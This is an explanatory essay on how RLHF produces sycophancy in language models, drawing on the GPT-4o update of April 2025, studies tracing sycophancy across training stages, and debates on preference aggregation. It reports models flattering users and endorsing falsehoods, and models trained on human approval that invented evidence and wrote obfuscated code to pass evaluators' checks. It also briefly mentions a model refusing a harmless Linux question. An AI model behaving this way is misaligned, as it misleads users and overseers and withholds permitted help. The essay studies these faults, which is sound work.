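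The penalty controls how often the policy endorses the myth, but not how persuasively. It lowers the reward of every endorsement equally, so charming ones still grow from 10% of endorsements to 98%. Users would hear the myth as often as before training, but in a more appealing form.

Applying the penalty also requires a program that detects when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. A policy could learn to exploit that program's errors. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

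One study tested whether real reward models favor agreement. It took factual questions, added pressure from a user with a mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling chose sycophantic answers more often as n grew, while on the rest it chose them less often. The same kind of training can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions but increase it on a large minority.

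Labelers might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as users do when they rate their conversations.

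### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such case was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

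The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

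Before its release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reaction more weight and released the version. Afterward the company said it would add such a test and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

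The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, their ratings will train a model to flatter and also make the flattering model look better in a trial. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

### Where sycophancy begins

Shapira and colleagues explain how sycophancy grows, but training can reinforce it only if the policy already produces some sycophantic answers. Two studies from late 2026 looked for the origin of sycophancy using open models whose developers had released versions from several stages of training.

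In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy all came from the supervised stage.

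Much of that fine-tuning data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced it indirectly. The preference data also had the bias that Shapira and colleagues' account requires. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated the sycophancy representation more than the rejected ones did.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only how often a model changed its answer. Suppose one model favors the right answer over a wrong one by 2 to 1 and another by 18 to 1, and a user's suggestion triples the odds of the wrong answer in both. Only the first model changes its answer, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

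Yao and colleagues measured the influence and the initial lead separately in 13 versions of open models. They found two behaviors with different origins:

- *Deference to a claim in the prompt* was present in every base model. A professor's claim moved the models more than an unreliable person's did.
- *Giving in to an objection* was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. When the user also named another answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

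The first behavior is reasonable for a predictor, since a professor's claim is evidence about the answer. It probably also appears early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining. Giving in to a bare objection is harder to defend, because the objection adds no new information about the question.

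The two studies conflict on how readily base models abandon correct answers under pressure. In Yang and colleagues' test of factual questions, base models did so 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after fine-tuning. The simulated users in that test gave reasons and cited sources, and an AI judge graded the models' free-form answers. Yao and colleagues used only a bare "I don't think that's right" and read the answer from the model's probabilities. Base models often write malformed replies in conversation, which makes free-form tests of them less reliable.

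### When judges can't check the work

Evaluators can also approve a wrong answer because its mistakes are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks that are hard to judge quickly. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

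For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For programs, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. The results below come from real people.

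| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When programming, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One wrong program passed 27% of the dataset's tests, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58%. Evaluators spotted the error in the original model's program more easily because its code was clearer.

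When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the question-answering setup. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training under these conditions could make the policy's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

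The critics reran the version with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they noted that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

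The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when a judge lacks the facts, which may become more common as models take on work that people can't easily check. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had meant the limited information to be part of a realistic design, though their paper doesn't mention it. The critics do accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

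### Help from AI critics

One remedy is to give judges an AI assistant that looks for mistakes. Wen and colleagues list several forms this could take, including written critiques, generated test cases and debates between models. They note that few studies had tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

Results from other kinds of work suggest that AI assistance can help human reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the paperwork in debt cases. An assistant that cited passages in the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%.

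An assistant can also pass on its own mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw an AI model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help when the verdict was wrong. Less leading forms of assistance misled people less. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes how hard it is to help judges who know that an AI system is usually but not always right.

The form of AI assistance can make a large difference to people's judgments. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations of an AI recommendation with "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance as with conventional explanations. If 30%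 of people would have chosen correctly with a conventional explanation, about 82% would do so with evaluative assistance. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4 to 28 times.

None of these four studies trained a policy on the assisted judgments. An assistant that catches the mistakes models make today might catch fewer from a policy that has learned which mistakes the assistant misses.

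### When people want different things

In the faults described so far, one answer is better and labelers fail to choose it. But sometimes labelers want different things. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first report on the episode, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it has to combine these preferences. If developers compare every pair of answers equally often, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss makes each answer's predicted average win rate against the others match its actual one. The answer with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward, even if most people would choose another.

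Suppose 60% of people rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last. The other 40% want as much information as possible, so they rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last.

| | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
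| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The detailed answer gets the highest reward, and the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the short one, though only 40% do. Without the rambling answer in the comparisons, the short answer would get the higher reward, so the developers' choice of which bad answers to include has reversed the ranking of the two good ones.

The detailed answer may be a fair compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But labelers never voted on whether to compromise or follow the majority, and comparisons don't record how much the answer matters to each person. More labels wouldn't resolve this, because the error comes from fitting one score to two sets of preferences.

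A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. That reward gives training no basis for favoring any of them, even though everyone has a clear preference.

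Recent proposals keep more of the disagreement. In 2025, Halpern and colleagues proposed learning several reward functions, so that the share of functions favoring one answer over another matches the share of people who do. In the table's example, two functions with weights of 60% and 40% would reproduce every comparison exactly. The reward distributions proposed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* could also represent disagreement. But developers would then have to distinguish disagreement from ignorance, because a pessimistic method would also penalize answers that one group loves and another dislikes.

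With several reward functions, someone still has to decide which one applies. Letting each user choose would respect differences in taste about length or tone. But if a reward were fitted to each user's own ratings, a user with a mistaken belief would also judge the responses to it, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst in that situation.

### Whether prohibitions are better signals than preferences

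Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the problem is asking which answer is better. What counts as better depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities that affect each other, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. Models learn surface features such as agreement instead. Cheng thinks asking what is wrong with an answer works better, because errors and violations are separate, checkable and limited in number. Each new prohibition rules out more bad answers, until almost anything left is acceptable. This position paper has no experiments, but other research provides some tests of the claim.

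There is some support for the idea that people judge faults more consistently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe the problems with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two people may disagree about which problem matters most but still agree that each found a real one. OpenAI also observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Cheng's main evidence is that training only on wrong answers can match ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics. The earlier results from training on wrong solutions also fit this. But in mathematics a program checks the answer, so the label "right" is as reliable as the label "wrong". These results show that pushing a model away from errors can be an efficient way to learn, not that people's prohibitions are more trustworthy than their preferences.

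Korbak and colleagues' results with unlikelihood training, which only makes bad text less likely, come closer to a test. A program could check for toxicity, personal information and badly formatted code, but the method worked well only for toxicity. Being able to check for bad text automatically was therefore not enough for the method to work well.

Cheng also cites Constitutional AI as a success for prohibitions. Its principles may be prohibitions, but the AI model uses them to choose between two answers, so the training signal is still a preference.

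Prohibitions can also be biased. A user who dislikes being corrected can press thumbs-down on an accurate answer, and the GPT-4o reward included those ratings. Two prohibitions can conflict. A rule against upsetting users and a rule against endorsing falsehoods may leave no acceptable reply to someone attached to a myth, except perhaps a refusal. A refusal breaks few rules but is often useless, as when a chat model wouldn't explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

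Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This narrower proposal is plausible for faults a judge can check without weighing them against anything else. But prohibitions wouldn't have made the supervised model mention the bike ride in its summary of the beach post, because omitting a useful detail is a violation only once someone has decided how much detail a summary needs.

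### Whether prediction avoids human error

Defenders of human feedback reply that models trained by next-token prediction also learn from fallible people, whose writing contains misconceptions, flattery and deference to authority. Tagging the text by quality doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the tags also depend on someone's judgment.

Next-token prediction reproduces human errors at about the rate people write them, while RLHF magnifies whatever tendency the judges have. If 20% of the relevant text endorses the myth about the Great Wall, a perfect predictor repeats it 20% of the time. RLHF with β at 0.5 raises that to 36% if labelers prefer endorsements 60% of the time, but lowers it to 10% if they prefer corrections equally often. Human feedback is therefore better than prediction where most judges can recognize the truth, and worse where they share a mistake or enjoy hearing it.

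Yang and colleagues' study provides the most direct evidence on this comparison because it followed the same models from one stage to the next. It counts against the view that sycophancy comes only from preference training. It doesn't show what pure prediction would do in a useful assistant, because the fine-tuning data had passed through other companies' preference-trained models. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that further training adds a fault that base models mostly lack, but they don't separate the effect of human preferences from that of the rest of the training. On the other side, human feedback roughly halved how often InstructGPT invented information. A fair test would start from one base model and give the same judges equal time to tag text for a predictor and to compare outputs for RLHF.

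Replacing human judgment with checked outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either. Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when rewarded for actual correctness, but checking answers to mathematics problems doesn't test how a model responds to someone's politics. In OLMo 3, one of Yang and colleagues' models, the score for agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference training, then by 11.7, its largest increase, in the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
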